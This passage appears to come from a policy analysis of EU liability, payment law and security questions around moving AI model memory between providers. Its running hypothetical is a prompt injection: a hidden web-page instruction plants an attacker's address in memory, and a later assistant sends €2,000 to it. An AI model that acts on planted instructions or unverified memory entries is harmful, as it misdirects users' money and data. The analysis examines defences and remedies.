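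The start date could matter in her case because an assistant already on the market before 9 December stays under the old rules unless its maker later modifies it substantially. Claimants may be able to argue that frequent model updates amount to substantial modification, but the courts will have to decide which updates count.

A claim requires a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not proof that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and how the product works with other products. A company that offers an import tool can reasonably expect imported memory to contain errors, so it is harder for the company to argue that a planted entry was unforeseeable.

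The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. This could help people whose assistant failed in a way that only its maker can investigate.

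The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use them privately. Financial loss on its own doesn't qualify, and neither does a violation of privacy.

| What happens after a transfer | Could the directive cover it? |
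|---|---|
| A false entry about an allergy leads to an injury | Yes |
| The import corrupts a private diary, and restoring it costs money | Yes |
| The import corrupts Mara's mixture of private and freelance notes | Probably not, because she also uses them for work |
| The new assistant reveals her supposed anxiety disorder to a client | No, unless it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
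| The assistant sends money to the wrong person | Not for the financial loss itself |

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Those claims still depend on national law.

### A 2,000 euro payment to the planted address

The planted address could misdirect Mara's money as well as her documents. Suppose it is an email address that the attacker has also linked to a payment account, and that Mara lives in the euro area. A printing company bills her €2,000 for packaging samples for a freelance client, and she asks her new assistant to deal with the bill. The assistant retrieves the entry about where her invoices go and mistakes the address for the printer's payment details. It then sends the attacker €2,000 through a payment initiator, and Mara still owes the printer the full amount.

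Payment law is the best place to start because it can provide a quick refund. The outcome depends on how she approved the payment.

| Approval | Likely status of the payment | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| Mara approves the amount and the recipient in her bank's app | Authorised | Mara |
| Mara lets the assistant pay bills from her printer without asking each time | Disputed, because the attacker isn't the printer | Mara or the bank |
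| The assistant pays without any permission to make payments | Unauthorised | The bank, unless Mara was grossly negligent |

In the first version, the bank did what Mara told it to do. Under PSD2, a payment counts as correct if it reaches the account number in the order, even if that was the wrong account. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but doesn't have to refund it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer. This would help if the assistant entered the printer's name and the bank warned Mara of a mismatch. If she dismissed the warning, she would have little chance of holding the bank liable.

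The second version is the hardest and may become common as people let agents pay for things. PSD2 depends on the payer's consent, but it wasn't written with software that chooses a recipient from memory in mind. Mara could argue that she consented to pay only her printer, and the bank could answer that she authorised an assistant to choose the account. The wording of her permission and the bank's authentication records would both matter, but the bank can't rely on those records alone to prove that she authorised the payment. Her freelance status may weaken this protection, because PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree to different rules on proof.

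If the payment counts as authorised, Mara could turn to data protection law. She could argue that the old company failed to keep her data accurate and secure when it stored a stranger's text as a fact about her. She could make a similar argument against the new company, which used an unverified entry to pay someone. Her financial loss is easy to show, but it is much harder to prove that either company broke the GDPR and that the violation caused the loss.

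| What Mara has to show | Evidence she needs | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The web page contained the hidden instruction | A copy of the page from that day | The attacker has changed or removed it |
| The old assistant stored the address because of the page | The original conversation and a link from it to the entry | Consolidation dropped the source, or Mara deleted the conversation |
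| The address was in the export | The pasted text | She didn't keep a copy |
| The new assistant took the address from the import | A label on the entry | The assistant merged it with later entries |
| The entry determined the payment | A log of what the model retrieved | The company didn't keep one |

The proof is most likely to fail at the second step. The old company can say that Mara might have typed the address herself, and an unlabelled entry doesn't disprove this. The new company can truthfully say that it received the address from her. If she closed her old account after the transfer, as a careful user might, she may have destroyed the best evidence. She would do better to save a copy of the pasted list and download her old conversations before deleting them.

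Even a complete record wouldn't fully settle liability, because each company can point to a later decision by someone else. The old company can point to the import, and the new one can point to Mara's review of the 40 entries. A court would have to decide whether skimming a list breaks the chain of causation or only reduces her compensation.

Product liability law offers her less. The new directive doesn't cover her €2,000 loss, even if the defect is clear, because the loss is financial and involves no injury or property damage. She might describe the planted entry as corrupted data, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and she uses the same memory for her freelance work. If the directive did apply, the attacker's role wouldn't reduce the companies' liability to her, although her own carelessness could.

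Finally, Mara could bring a claim under her contract with either provider. Consumer terms for online services commonly disclaim the accuracy of the service's output and limit the company's liability. EU law can invalidate unfair terms in consumer contracts, but Mara was paying a business expense, so a company could dispute that she was acting as a consumer. The outcome might depend on how much of her use is for work. Even if a court struck out the liability limit, she would still have to prove that the provider breached the contract and that the breach caused the harm.

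Mara's loss is also too small to justify much litigation. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, but hiring an expert to reconstruct two assistants' memory records might cost more than she lost.

PSD2 handles its own cases better largely because a customer who didn't authorise a payment can get a refund without proving how the error happened. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for agents, under which the company whose agent made the payment refunds the user first and then recovers the money from whoever stored the false entry. This would give that company a strong reason to confirm recipients and keep logs. It would also raise the cost of offering such agents, and some users might become careless or make false claims. A refund rule wouldn't help much with the other three entries, because no payment can make the new company's staff forget a diagnosis,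 a divorce or an unreleased product.

### Security and lock-in

Zep's *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy* argues from these risks that memory shouldn't move at all. It objects to personal memory "wallets" that would carry a user's details from one agent to another, because one poisoned entry could spread to dozens of agents and each company could then blame another. The company that used the entry would blame the memory platform, the platform would say it was only following the user's permissions, and the company where the poisoning happened would say it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Zep calls the liability problem "unsolvable" and thinks the risk is probably uninsurable.

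Zep sells memory systems to developers of AI agents, so it benefits if companies keep memory inside their own products. Its account of the blame problem is still accurate, as Mara's case shows, but "unsolvable" is too strong. Banks, payment initiators and data-access firms could also blame one another, and legislators dealt with much of that problem through refunds, a right of recovery and compulsory insurance. Zep's main security example, an attack on the memory of an autonomous driving agent, did not involve transferring a user's memory between assistants.

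Some of Zep's other arguments are better. Unlike a bank transaction, a memory can mean different things in different applications. For example, a mental health chatbot could badly misread a user's interest in "shooting" when it refers to a sport. Zep also argues that most users don't want to decide which memories each agent may see, and would either allow everything or give up. It prefers automatic limits on how long assistants keep memories, clear summaries, and simple commands for deleting whole categories. Those measures would be useful whether or not memory can move between applications.

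Zep's economic argument is less convincing. Zep argues that banks had less to lose by sharing data because they make their money from other services, while AI companies' advantage depends on user data. But the American dispute over fees shows that banks also treat access to data as valuable. Zep also says that no law requires AI companies to make memory portable. This overlooks Article 20 of the GDPR, although that article may not cover inferred entries.

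Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) give a more formal reason for caution in *Beyond Provenance*. In their economic model, the user and the company must both put in effort to keep a memory up to date and useful. Letting more services use the memory raises its current value, but each use also exposes the user, so less new memory is created and the stock is smaller in the long run. Mara might stop telling any assistant about her health if she expected the information to travel.

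This result is theoretical, and the researchers tested their methods on a synthetic economy, so it doesn't show that real users would hold back. It also doesn't support leaving control with the companies, because Chen and colleagues find that dividing the rights works better than giving full ownership to either the user or the platform. They consider portability, and users' awareness of how others use their memory, more important than formal ownership, and argue that no established company has a reason to provide portability voluntarily. Anthropic and Google do let users export data, but their import tools mainly help them win customers from competitors.

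Supporters of portability think insecure transfers should be made safer, so the Data Transfer Initiative wants companies to vet each other. It also fears that online services will go back to trapping users by holding on to their data. The Initiative has an interest in this debate because it promotes transfers and runs the Data Trust Registry.

In August 2025, Riley saw no significant lock-in that kept people from switching assistants, so the concern about lock-in was mostly about the future. Riley argued in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (2025) that widespread use of good transfer tools could make burdensome new rules unnecessary, but that regulators should step in if services began to lock up data.

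Vetting companies answers only part of Zep's objection. It can keep Mara's memory away from dishonest or careless ones, but it doesn't check the entries themselves. Two accredited companies could transfer the planted address over a secure connection without either noticing it. Preventing the payment requires an origin label or confirmation of the exact recipient, whichever companies are involved.

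Blocking the transfer wouldn't remove the danger either, because the false address was already in Mara's old assistant, which could have made the same payment. A transfer adds risk mainly by exposing the entry to an assistant with different tools and by destroying evidence of where the entry came from. These risks justify requiring labels, logs and confirmation, and justify a complete ban only if those measures fail.

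In its European guidance, the Article 29 Working Party says that a company must authenticate the person requesting data and may send the data in a form that protects trade secrets, but can't refuse solely because of a potential business risk. A provider could therefore impose limited restrictions, such as delaying a suspicious export, asking the user to log in again or warning them about an entry with no known source.

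Regulators can also check whether a company that refuses to send memory to competitors because planted entries might spread still shares the same memory among its own email, shopping and payment applications. If it does, security is probably not its main concern.
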